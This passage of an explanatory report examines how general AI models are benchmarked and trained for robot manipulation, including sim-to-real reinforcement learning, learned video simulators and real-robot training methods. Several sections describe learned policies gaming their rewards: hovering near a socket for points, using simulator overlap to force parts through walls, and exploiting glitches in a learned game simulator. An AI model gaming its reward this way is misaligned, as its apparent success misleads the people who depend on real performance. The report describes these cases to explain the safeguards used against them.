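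*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern over more tasks. The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five categories: generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions. The generalisation tasks have up to 25 irrelevant objects scattered over the table. In one memory task, a conveyor carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Astra briefly had the highest average on the leaderboard, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

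Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines the individual task results behind the average score. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It did badly on tasks that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. The newsletter concludes that another model might have ranked first if the test had included a couple more tasks of the kind Astra is weak at.

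Adding a few tasks can change which model ranks first. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 80% on 25 knowledge tasks and 10% on 17 precision tasks averages 52%, ahead of a model that scores 50% on everything. If three more precision tasks are added and it scores 10% on those too, its average falls to 49% and it drops behind. Astra's brief lead is good evidence that a general model can compete with specialised ones, but a ranking this sensitive to the choice of tasks can't show which is better for factory work.

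### Scores with partial credit

Many robot benchmarks give points for unfinished tasks. Under a simple scoring rule, a robot that completes *j* of a task's *m* stages gets 100 × *j*/*m* points. Suppose plugging in a cable has four stages: reach, grasp, align and latch. A robot that aligns the plug every time but never latches it would score 75 out of 100, even though its success rate is zero.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a humanoid robot benchmark with partial credit on 25 November 2026. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points, and the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

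GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71 points. If every attempt counts equally, the 39 unfinished attempts earned about a quarter of full marks on average. Its successes were unevenly spread across tasks. It played a toy piano and got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but neither it nor any other model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack. Whenever a model successfully moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it.

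Partial credit is useful when nearly every attempt fails, because it can show whether a new model gets further than the old one. But it can also rank models in the wrong order. In the Anthropic tests, Claude Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6 but finished significantly more tasks. Full success is the better measure for the forecast, because a manufacturer that buys a robot to connect cables cares about how many cables it connects.

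### The software around the model

A score for "Astra" also depends on the control software, which determines what images and readings the model receives, what commands it can give and how long it waits between them. Robocurve measured the effect by having Astra stand three bottles upright using two versions of this software. The newer version let Astra set movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for another AI response after each.

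| | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Luck may have contributed to the rise in successes, since there were ten attempts each, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold fall in time. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly showed a similar dependence. It reached 97% on the six easiest of 18 tasks, but 66% with other control software, and only 60% on capping a pen.

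Berman and colleagues found, across many models and robots, that the same model could look strong with one method of control and weak with another. The models commanded motors directly, wrote controller code, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a policy someone else had trained. No model could make the humanoid robot stand up from the floor by direct control or by writing code, though models could write code that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds.

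Human engineers supply part of the ability that such scores measure. *CaP-X* tested twelve general models that control robots through code. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, even the best models failed without ready-made functions from human programmers, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt.

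This need not count against the forecast, which allows the model to use ordinary software. It would count against the forecast if engineers had to write new control software for every job, because that is much of the work they already do to program a conventional robot. The bottle test suggests they may not have to, since the improved controls came from tools developed with Codex, OpenAI's own coding system. The dependence on software matters less if a general model can write its own control software for a new machine, but so far the evidence that it can comes from light, simple tasks.

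### OpenAI closes its robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the robotics researchers joined the company's main research team, while those working on hardware and applications went to its product organisation. OpenAI said the change was meant to speed up its robotics work. It still plans a humanoid robot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a public demonstration in 2027.

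OpenAI gave a technical reason for the decision. At the start of the year, its researchers had assumed the best route to robotics was to build on models such as its video generator, Sora, because producing realistic video requires some implicit modelling of physics. OpenAI said its general models had since proved directly applicable to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the decision as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

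The decision is evidence of what a well-informed company expects, though OpenAI also had other reasons to simplify. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it had already dropped Sora to free computing power for products with better prospects. It has also changed course once before, when it wound down a robotics team in 2020, partly for lack of robot data, and started a new one in 2024. Its latest plan supports the "one system" part of the forecast but relies less on video than the training recipe does.

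Two months earlier, Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, made the broader case in *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026). He argues that a general model can use a robot as a tool, much as it uses a calculator or a web browser. The model runs in a data centre, so the robot needs no new chips or sensors, only software that sends sensor readings to the model and receives its commands. The same model could then operate a car or a factory arm. Isola argues that intelligence could spread to existing machines much faster this way than if engineers adapted a model to each type of robot. He does not claim that this makes any single robot better, and he says that dedicated systems still perform far better.

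### Delay, and what a large model can do about it

Isola also identifies the main weakness of this arrangement, which is the time a large model takes to respond. Astra often pauses for seconds before its next movement. This is only a minor problem when it is handling a block on a table, because the block stays where it is. But if a robot is pushing a plug towards a socket at 5 millimetres a second and the plug catches on the rim, a controller that responds in 73 milliseconds lets the gripper travel about 0.4 millimetres further, while one that takes three seconds lets it travel 15 millimetres, which would probably bend the pins.

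Engineers can make the arm stop automatically when the force gets too high, or move it in tiny steps and wait after each one. Neither method works for a machine that has to keep moving to stay upright.

| Controller or task | Decisions per second |
|---|---|
| General models in Anthropic's tests, answering without extended reasoning | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Largest version of RT-2 | 1 to 3 |
| π0, at one new run of motion every 73 milliseconds | About 14 |
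| Needed to control the legged robots in Anthropic's tests | About 83 |

Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the models generated their responses, to measure what the models could do if speed didn't matter. Someone else did the same with Astra and a simulated four-legged robot, and Huxiu reports that 250 responses produced about five seconds of walking.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra won't take over everything in robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also much too large to run on board a robot, which would probably need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. This would matter more in mines and on ships, where connections can be poor, than in factories. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, disagrees about the long run and thinks it "totally possible" that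 one large model could be good at both reasoning and action.

Cost follows a similar pattern. A trial with Astra reportedly cost $9.46 and took 6 minutes, compared with $0.15 and 1.4 minutes for the best specialised model. The forecast sets cost aside, but cost affects learning. At those rates, 10,000 practice attempts would cost about $95,000 and take 1,000 robot-hours with Astra, versus $1,500 and about 230 robot-hours with the specialised model.

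One answer to these objections is to let the large model work through a small, fast one. It can do this in at least three ways.

A general model can supervise a specialised one. In Anthropic's tests, general models reviewed a specialised model's proposed movements and decided whether to accept them. Older general models made performance much worse by interfering. With the best recent ones, the pair kept most of the specialised model's performance but still did worse overall than the specialised model alone. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the specialised model could not do by itself.

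A language model can write the robot's program in advance. An earlier system, CaP-Agent0, called a language model up to 66 times in a single attempt, and its success rate fell from 68% to 24% without those repeated calls. *Robotics Harness Optimization* instead uses the model to improve the code before anyone uses it, and the robot then runs this code unchanged during the job. It succeeded 70% of the time on the same family of simulated tasks, so the long delays during the job were avoidable on those tasks.

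Finally, the large model can teach a specialised one. The simplest method is to have the specialised model imitate recordings of the large model's successful attempts instead of an operator's demonstrations. Where the large model succeeds only 10% of the time, as with the puzzle piece, each usable recording takes about ten attempts. The large model can also run the training instead of providing demonstrations. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, which lets general models reset a task, check the result, study the failures and revise the training code for policies on several real robots at once.

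Using a large model to teach smaller ones is the most convincing reply to the problem of delay, but it changes what the forecast would mean. If a large model produces ten thousand small policies, one for each job, then a single system would be able to learn any job, but a collection of models would do the work. A factory owner might not care about that difference, but the "one system" in the forecast could then describe only the large model.

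### How far skills transfer

Whether one model is enough also depends on **transfer**, which is success on objects, places, machines or tasks that were not in the training data. Each of these has to be tested separately. Figure's Helix 2.5, for instance, did three jobs in homes it had never been in, but it had trained for those jobs.

Researchers measure transfer in two main ways. The first is to divide the success rate in new conditions, *s*_new, by the rate in familiar ones, *s*_old. A robot whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% has kept two thirds of its performance. The second is to compare how many demonstrations of a new task a policy needs to reach a given success rate with and without pretraining. If it needs *n*₀ when trained from scratch and *n*₁ when pretrained, pretraining has reduced the data requirement by a factor of *n*₀/*n*₁.

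Both measures can mislead if the test resembles the training data too closely. NVIDIA warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulator may have memorised the setup. Small samples also make the results less certain. Even after 70 attempts, an observed success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 96%.

Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute reported an unusually careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, adapted it to individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained on only one task each. They ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the people running the real trials did not know which policy they were testing.

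The adapted policy generally did better than the single-task ones, especially when conditions differed from those in training, and it learned new tasks with three to five times less data. Before adaptation, the results were mixed. This supports the forecast's premise that skills carry over between tasks. But a job that would have taken 200 demonstrations still takes 40 to 67, and somebody has to provide them for each new job. Adapting the policy separately to every task also gives the engineer a different set of weights for each, so the result is again a family of models rather than a single one.

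Physical Intelligence went further in April 2026, when it claimed that its model had succeeded at tasks nobody had taught it. The forecast depends on this kind of transfer, but "untaught" tasks can vary widely in how new they are. A robot that has learned to open drawers and to put cups on shelves may never have put a cup in a drawer, but that task would be new only as a combination of familiar actions. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how closely the nearest training examples matched the tests, which is hard to establish for a large private dataset.

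In August 2026 two other developers, the start-ups Generalist and Skild, showed specialised models that could perform a task after just one human demonstration. Generalist's GEN-1.5 also removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block inside, though nobody had told it to. A day after the announcement, Robocurve found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a general model, could handle the covered bowl too, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. Two quite different kinds of training had produced the same small piece of common sense, so neither is obviously the only way to teach a model to apply its skills to new situations.

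Tests in unfamiliar places also look encouraging. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that Stanford researchers connected Astra to a Unitree robot and had it tidy a kitchen it had not seen before, without further training. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, proposes that a robot should be able to complete 80% of its assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments, from spoken or written commands alone. This threshold is reasonable for a household robot, but the result would depend on who chose the tasks. Testing mostly tidying would provide little evidence about whether a robot that can wire a control cabinet can also line up a pump shaft.

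Precision seems to generalise least. Huxiu reports that Physical Intelligence's general model can easily pick up a screwdriver, but that lining it up quickly and accurately with a 3-millimetre screw required further training by reinforcement learning on that task.

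## Reinforcement learning in simulation

Engineers use simulation where they can for trial-and-error practice, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. Of the stages in the training recipe, this one has been used on robots long enough to show fairly clearly where it works.

### The training loop

For the cable and the battery pack, the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers load 3D models of the arm, plug and socket into a physics engine, which is software that computes how bodies move and collide. They enter masses, friction and motor strengths from data sheets or measurements.
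2. They write a program that computes the reward. This is easier than on a real line because the simulator stores the exact position of every part.
3. They run thousands of copies at once on graphics chips. At normal speed, 4,096 copies produce about 170 days of practice every hour.
4. They give each copy slightly different physics, such as a heavier plug, a stickier rim or a slower motor.
5. They copy the finished policy to the real arm and run it there.

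Engineers have to design the reward carefully. Suppose the program gives up to 1 point per step for holding the plug close to the socket, and 10 points for latching it, which ends the attempt. With 200 steps left, a policy that hovers in front of the socket collects nearly 200 points before discounting, while one that plugs in the cable collects about 10, so training will strengthen the hovering. Engineers can avoid this by rewarding only the reduction in distance at each step.

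Roboticists call the random variation in step 4 domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one setting of the physics and p(ξ) for the range of settings, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward over all of them:

E_ξ∼p [ E( Σ γᵗrₜ | π, ξ ) ]

A policy that works at every friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8 should also work on the real socket if the socket's friction lies in that range. But the policy may push more cautiously than any one socket requires. Engineers can vary only the properties that the simulator represents. If the simulated cable always springs back straight, no friction setting will make it behave like a cable that has spent a year in a coil.

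Step 5 is also complicated because a real arm gets camera images instead of exact positions. Engineers therefore often train two policies. A teacher policy learns from the simulator's exact positions, and then a student policy, which will run on the robot, learns to imitate the teacher using only simulated camera images.

### From a Rubik's Cube to factory parts

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the best-known early success, trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which face to turn. Training began with a single value for each physical property, such as the cube's size. Whenever the network did well at the edge of a property's range, such as with the largest cube so far, the program widened that range. The network also had a memory, so it could adapt to a particular cube while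 handling it.

After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face turns and 20% of those that needed 26. It could keep going with a rubber glove on or two fingers tied together. The experiment showed that randomised simulation can teach a difficult contact-rich task, but even after that much practice, the success rate was too low for a factory.

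Assembly adds the problem of tight fits. Physics engines commonly let solid parts overlap a little before pushing them apart, and a policy can learn to use that overlap to force a peg through the wall of a hole. NVIDIA's *IndustReal* (2023) reduced the problem by giving an attempt less weight in training the more the parts overlapped, and no weight beyond a limit. In about 600 trials on a real arm, the resulting policies inserted pegs, meshed gears and plugged in connectors with success rates of 83% to 99%, depending on the task.

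NVIDIA's *AutoMate* (2024) expanded the range to 100 different pairs of parts. Policies that were each trained on a single pair reached at least 80% success in simulation on 80 of the pairs. A single network also reached that level, but it was trained on only 20 pairs. Results on the real robot were about as good as in simulation.

Progress since then has been fastest in walking. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training a humanoid to walk in that time on one consumer graphics card. Figure trained the whole-body controller of Helix 02, its January 2026 humanoid model, in more than 200,000 simulations running at once.

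In grasping, NVIDIA's *VIRAL* (2025) used the teacher-and-student method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to work from camera images. The robot walked between tables, putting objects down and picking others up, for up to 54 cycles in a row with no training on the real machine. In assembly, *SRSA* (2025) starts each new policy from the existing one that seems most likely to suit the new parts, and its policies had an average success rate of 90% on a real arm. These assembly results all involve rigid parts, such as a plug, and don't cover flexible ones, such as the cable attached to it.

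### How small errors add up

A short calculation shows why the length of a task matters. Run the same policy from the same starting point in the simulator and in reality. Suppose that at every step the two differ by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event has a probability in one that differs by more than ε from its probability in the other. It is then possible to pair the two runs so that they stay identical at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. Over *H* steps they stay identical throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. If we assume the worst about every pair of runs that separates, then

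|P_real(success) − P_sim(success)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and a policy succeeds 96% of the time in simulation. If plugging in the cable takes 50 steps (2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second), the real success rate can differ by at most 5 percentage points, so it is at least 91%. If the job also includes finding the cable and routing it past a bracket, and takes 1,000 steps, Hε equals 1 and the simple bound guarantees nothing. The tighter expression in the middle still allows a difference of 63 percentage points, which would be too weak a guarantee for factory use.

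This bound is a worst case and is hard to apply literally, because total variation is a strict measure. If the simulator and reality were both perfectly predictable but differed by a micrometre, ε would be 1, even though the difference might not matter. The bound also ignores the policy's ability to detect and correct a small discrepancy, which then does no harm however many steps follow.

### Why walking came first

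Walking transferred from simulation so early in large part because it is self-correcting. A humanoid takes thousands of control steps to cross a warehouse, far beyond the range where the bound is useful. But if a foot lands two centimetres from where the simulator predicted, the robot can compensate with its next footstep, whereas a plug that is two centimetres off misses its socket.

Walking is also easier to simulate. Most of the moving parts belong to the robot, which is rigid, and its maker has the drawings. The main contact is between the feet and the ground. Joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body measure nearly everything the policy needs, so the robot can walk on ordinary ground without interpreting camera images. The motors were once a serious source of error, but in 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich recorded how a four-legged robot's motors responded, trained a small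 network to reproduce those responses, and put that network in the simulator.

Factory materials are harder to simulate. Friction between two surfaces can resist a sideways force of up to μ times the force pressing them together. If the arm presses the plug against the rim with 30 newtons, the plug starts to slide at 6 newtons of sideways force when μ is 0.2 but at 12 newtons when μ is 0.4, and a film of oil can change μ by that much. A cable can bend and twist at every point along its length, and its shape depends on past handling. Cloth poses the same problem in two dimensions, and it also touches itself inside folds that cameras can't see. Accurately simulating a splash of coolant takes so much computing that running thousands of copies is impractical.

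A simulator normally starts every attempt with a new socket, whereas the socket on a test rig may be worn from 10,000 insertions. Engineers can randomise the simulated socket's looseness, but they first have to measure some worn sockets to choose the range.

### Simulators that learn from video

Materials that are hard to simulate are one reason to replace the physics engine with a world model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) notes that physics simulators are hard to tune and hard to extend to soft objects and liquids. A world model trained on video has already learned something about both in pretraining. After each simulated attempt at a task, a person or another network judges from the video whether the attempt succeeded.

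NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) combines images, video, sound and robot actions in one model. It can predict the result of an action, infer which action led to a result, or serve as the starting point for a robot policy. Sound could help a robot detect that a latch has clicked shut, if the training recordings captured the click.

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) further trained a general video model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The resulting simulator generates three camera views together, so that the wrist and head views agree. PrimeSim came first on four of five sets of tests against five other learned simulators, including the small version of Cosmos 3. PrimeSim scored 86 and Cosmos 3 scored 61 for not generating false contacts, but they scored only 37 and 25 on the set that checks how objects respond when a robot pushes, pulls, rotates or drops them.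 A policy for plugging in cables would need to be trained on these responses to contact.

*Hydra-0* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of simulator. A physics engine computes how the robot will move, since its geometry is known, and a video model predicts what will happen to everything else. A set of points on the robot's surface, tracked across the image, links the two. Because the points describe visible motion and not motor commands, the video model can also train on videos of human hands. Most of its training data show soft objects such as cloth, cables and bags.

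Learned simulators are still slow. PrimeSim produces about ten time steps per second on one data-centre chip, enough to simulate one robot at normal speed. A physics engine can simulate thousands of robots on a single chip, though it slows down when it has to render camera images.

### Do their scores predict real success?

The best test of a simulator is to run the same policies in it and on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues did this with Veo, Google's video generator, after adapting it to robot recordings. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

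The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object, then rebuilt those scenes in the laboratory. Veo correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce the strongest policy's performance most, the cloth less, and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this could partly be luck because the test covered only a few kinds of change.

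| Learned simulator | Compared with | Agreement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | A real two-armed robot | Accurate ranking, success rates too low | Attempts lasted 8 seconds |
| PrimeSim | A physics simulator, LIBERO | Correlation 0.99, average error 2.8 points | No comparison of success rates on real robots |
| Hydra-0 | A simulated benchmark, RoboLab | Correlation 0.96, average error 5.7 points | Replayed recorded robot motion |

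The two highest correlations in the table come from comparisons with other simulators, so they provide little evidence about the sim-to-real gap. Hydra-0's test was also easier because Li and colleagues gave the model the robot's recorded motion and had it predict what would happen to the objects. The policy never had to react to the generated images, so an error in one image could not cause a bad move. They also replayed some real cloth-folding attempts, and the generated videos preserved the difference between success and failure, but they reported no success rates for that test.

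Predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with the real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed 80%, 90% and 96% of the time in reality and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 48%, the correlation is 1. An engineer could use that simulator to choose the best policy but not to decide whether it was ready for the production line. A simpler video model in the PrimeSim tests had a correlation of 0.91 with the physics simulator, but it underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points and also put several policies in the wrong order.

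In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that make a learned simulator trustworthy. They took 324,000 generated clips from more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into complete attempts of 20 to 30 clips each. People then scored how well each attempt matched what had happened on a real robot.

Some common measures of video quality were misleading. Simulators with steadier backgrounds tended to get worse scores, with a correlation of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background. A general AI model's ratings of contact and force were no use either, with a correlation of −0.11. An AI judge trained on people's scores did much better, giving exactly the same score as people in about 88% of videos. Sharper, more consistent pictures went with higher scores, but this was partly because the scoring rules rewarded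 realistic video.

Long attempts were the hardest. Over 40 seconds, the output of general video models began plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and one object turned into another. Davies and colleagues measured a similar decline in PrimeSim over attempts of one to nearly two minutes. In a version trained only on short clips, the squared pixel error grew roughly 70-fold from start to end. Training on complete attempts and adding a better memory for earlier frames cut that growth to about fourfold. The bound describes this accumulation of error, and these experiments show that engineers can reduce it considerably.

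Learned simulators are already useful for finding dangerous mistakes. Choromanski and colleagues had Veo generate scenes with hazards. In one, a robot told to quickly grab a red block moved its gripper into a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

### Can a policy exploit a learned simulator?

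Using a simulator to rank finished policies is easier than using it to train one. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including moves that succeed only because of errors in the simulator. In 2023 and 2024, a supporter of the training recipe and a critic argued on an online forum about whether learned simulators could avoid this problem.

The supporter gave the example of people who play a simulation game until they start winning through glitches that have no real-world equivalent. A robot that learns to exploit such glitches gets worse with practice. The supporter thought learned simulators would solve the problem, since they can keep improving as real robots send back data. The critic replied that learned simulators probably have glitches too.

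Ha and Schmidhuber had already shown this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player discovered movements that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the actual game, no better than random play. Making the imitation more random lowered the player's average there to 918 but raised its average in the actual game to 1,092. The critic was therefore right about the glitches, and randomisation helped with learned physics as it had with programmed physics.

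PrimeSim provides a more encouraging recent case. Davies and colleagues improved a policy inside it with a method called GRPO, which makes eight attempts from the same starting point and compares them. An attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

A = (r − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight).

If five attempts succeed and three fail, each success gets about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29, and training makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from them. After 200 rounds of training, the policy's success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim and from 61.7% to 73.2% in the physics simulator. Nearly the whole gain carried over, so the policy was not exploiting glitches much. But the training was deliberately short, and longer training would give the policy more chances to find them.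 Davies and colleagues say it remains open whether such training would improve a policy on a real robot.

The supporter also argued that a learned simulator cannot drift away from reality because every prediction starts from the present camera frame. Experiments support a weaker version of this. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) tested a method that starts short runs in a learned model from states the learner has actually reached. On a simulated four-legged walker, the method needed about a tenth as much experience as a leading method without a learned model. Restarting keeps *H* small in the bound, which works well for a robot that plans its next few moves and then looks again. It helps less with training on a thousand-step job, because the later steps start from frames the simulator generated, unless a real robot has already been that far.

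The current frame also contains only what the camera recorded. The critic pointed out that a simulator won't predict Geiger counter readings if its training data has none, and that a picture of coffee spilled on a laptop doesn't show which components got wet. The objection holds up in practice, since Li and colleagues report that Hydra-0's videos can leave it unclear whether the robot has secured an object. They suggest adding depth, touch and force sensing. More sensors would help with the half-seated latch, but engineers would have to know which ones to install before collecting the data. The supporter eventually conceded that a learned simulator probably wouldn't cover repair work.

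The supporter's other safeguard was to have the simulator report its confidence, so that training could learn less from uncertain predictions. IndustReal does something similar when it discounts attempts with overlapping parts, and it works because a computer can measure overlap exactly. For learned models, *MOPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2020) subtracts an estimate *u* of the model's error from the reward,

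r̃ = r − λu,

where λ sets how cautious the policy should be. This improved results on standard simulated control tasks. The critic objected that a network can be confidently wrong, as image classifiers are when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. The fireball game shows that this can happen without anyone intending it, since the player did worst in the real game when the imitation was most certain about what would come next.

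Confidence estimates therefore reduce the risk without removing it. One common estimate comes from training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ, but if none of the recordings includes a half-seated latch coming loose, all the networks may predict that it will hold. The supporter's test of comparing each prediction with what the sensors record next is better for such cases. If the model predicts that a repaired laptop will start and its screen stays blank, the robot has evidence that the model is wrong and can ask a person for help. However, this test requires a real laptop, and the robot can run it only after acting on the prediction.

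## Reinforcement learning on real machines

Real machines run into problems that nobody thought to simulate. A Physical Intelligence robot was folding cardboard sheets into boxes for chocolates when a new shipment arrived with poor perforations. The sheets stuck together, so the robot had two on the table instead of one. Tobi Springenberg told Sequoia Capital that this would never have come up in a tidy simulator, which would have supplied single sheets. On the real job, the robot could practise pulling the sheets apart.

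### What changes when practice is physical

Physical practice is slow. If plugging in a cable takes 10 seconds and unplugging it takes 5, one arm can make 3,840 attempts in a 16-hour day. A simulator running 4,096 copies of the task at normal speed makes more attempts than that in 10 seconds.

A person or a machine also has to reset the scene after each attempt. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms at Berkeley to assemble computer parts, furniture and a car dashboard. Between attempts, either the arm followed a scripted reset motion or an operator put things back by hand. For the memory card task, the team counted an attempt as successful if the card was fully in its slot but not locked, because an unlocked card is easy to pull out again. Training therefore covered every step except closing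 the lock, which the arm could do afterwards with an extra push.

Mistakes can break things, especially early in training. The Berkeley system, HIL-SERL, reduced this risk with a controller that makes the arm behave like a spring. The arm pushes with a force *F* = *k*(x_target − x_actual), and the software limits the distance between the target and actual positions. For example, with a stiffness *k* of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, the arm can't push harder than about 10 newtons, whatever the policy outputs.

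Finally, the robot needs a way to detect success. Luo and colleagues trained a small image classifier for each task on about 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but even this accuracy can produce many false rewards when most attempts fail. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the classifier misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. On average, it will reward 9.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so about a third of the rewards will reinforce failed attempts. The team collected extra pictures where needed to correct such errors.

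### RECAP, step by step

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trains a large robot model under these conditions. Their method is called RECAP, for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It works like this:

1. The team pretrains a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then trains it further on demonstrations of one job.
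2. Robots attempt the job, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
4. A computer uses these estimates to label each recorded action "positive" if it went sufficiently better than expected and "negative" otherwise. Corrections by the operator always count as positive.
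5. The policy trains on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the input is set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that had earned that label.

The team can then repeat steps 2 to 5.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. For an attempt that will succeed, the value *V*(o) is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is

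A = (rewards over the *N* steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Suppose a plug is touching the rim of its socket and the value function estimates that success is 100 steps away. If the arm wiggles the plug for 10 steps and the estimate falls to 60, the advantage is −10 − 60 + 100 = +30, so the wiggle saved 30 steps. If the arm instead shoves the plug for 10 steps and jams it, raising the estimate to 140, the advantage is −10 − 140 + 100 = −50. The wiggle gets a positive label and the shove a negative one, even if both attempts eventually succeed.

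Plain imitation doesn't make this distinction, so it copies an operator's hesitations along with the good moves. Throwing away the bad recordings would fix that but waste much of the data. RECAP keeps them and uses the label to help the policy tell good moves from bad ones. In the team's comparison, two established reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data achieved much lower throughput than RECAP.

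The team tested RECAP on a pair of stationary arms with simple two-fingered grippers. The table gives the success rate after training and the change in throughput (successful completions per hour).

| Job | Time limit | Success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Below 90% | More than doubled |
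| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | About 90% each for folding and labelling | Doubled |

The failure rate roughly halved on varied laundry and espresso. Most of the gain in throughput probably came from speed, at least for espresso. If a robot's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, its failure rate halves, but it completes only 12.5% more jobs per hour at the same pace. To double its throughput, it must also work about 1.8 times as fast.

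The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. If practice had the same time limit as the test, that comes to at most 33 robot-hours. Boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections, or at most 320 robot-hours on the same assumption. Box throughput fell after the first round before it doubled. In a separate test, the team used two rounds of 600 attempts to correct one error, folding a shirt with the collar face down, and the policy then succeeded 97% of the time.

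These numbers support the forecast's premise that reinforcement learning only has to correct a policy that is already nearly right. Springenberg says that in the espresso job, the robot at first pressed the ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, but became gentler after 30 to 50 corrected attempts. People still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in with corrections. Amin and colleagues say that the robot explores little by itself, so it relies on chance variation in its movements and on human corrections to find new solutions.

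### Other results, and whether the skill carries over

HIL-SERL had already shown in 2024 that a robot can master one contact-rich task within hours of training. Its operators gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of most tasks, then corrected the robot as it practised, often at first and hardly at all by the end. Picking up a USB connector and plugging it in, which is close to the cable job, took 2.5 hours. Most other tasks took 1 to 2 hours, and fitting a flexible timing belt over pulleys took 6. The policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task, while policies trained by imitation with a similar amount of human help averaged about 50%. A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.6%.

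Without demonstrations or corrections, the same method failed every time on the three tasks the team checked. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Trial and error worked because people kept returning the robot to positions from which it could succeed.

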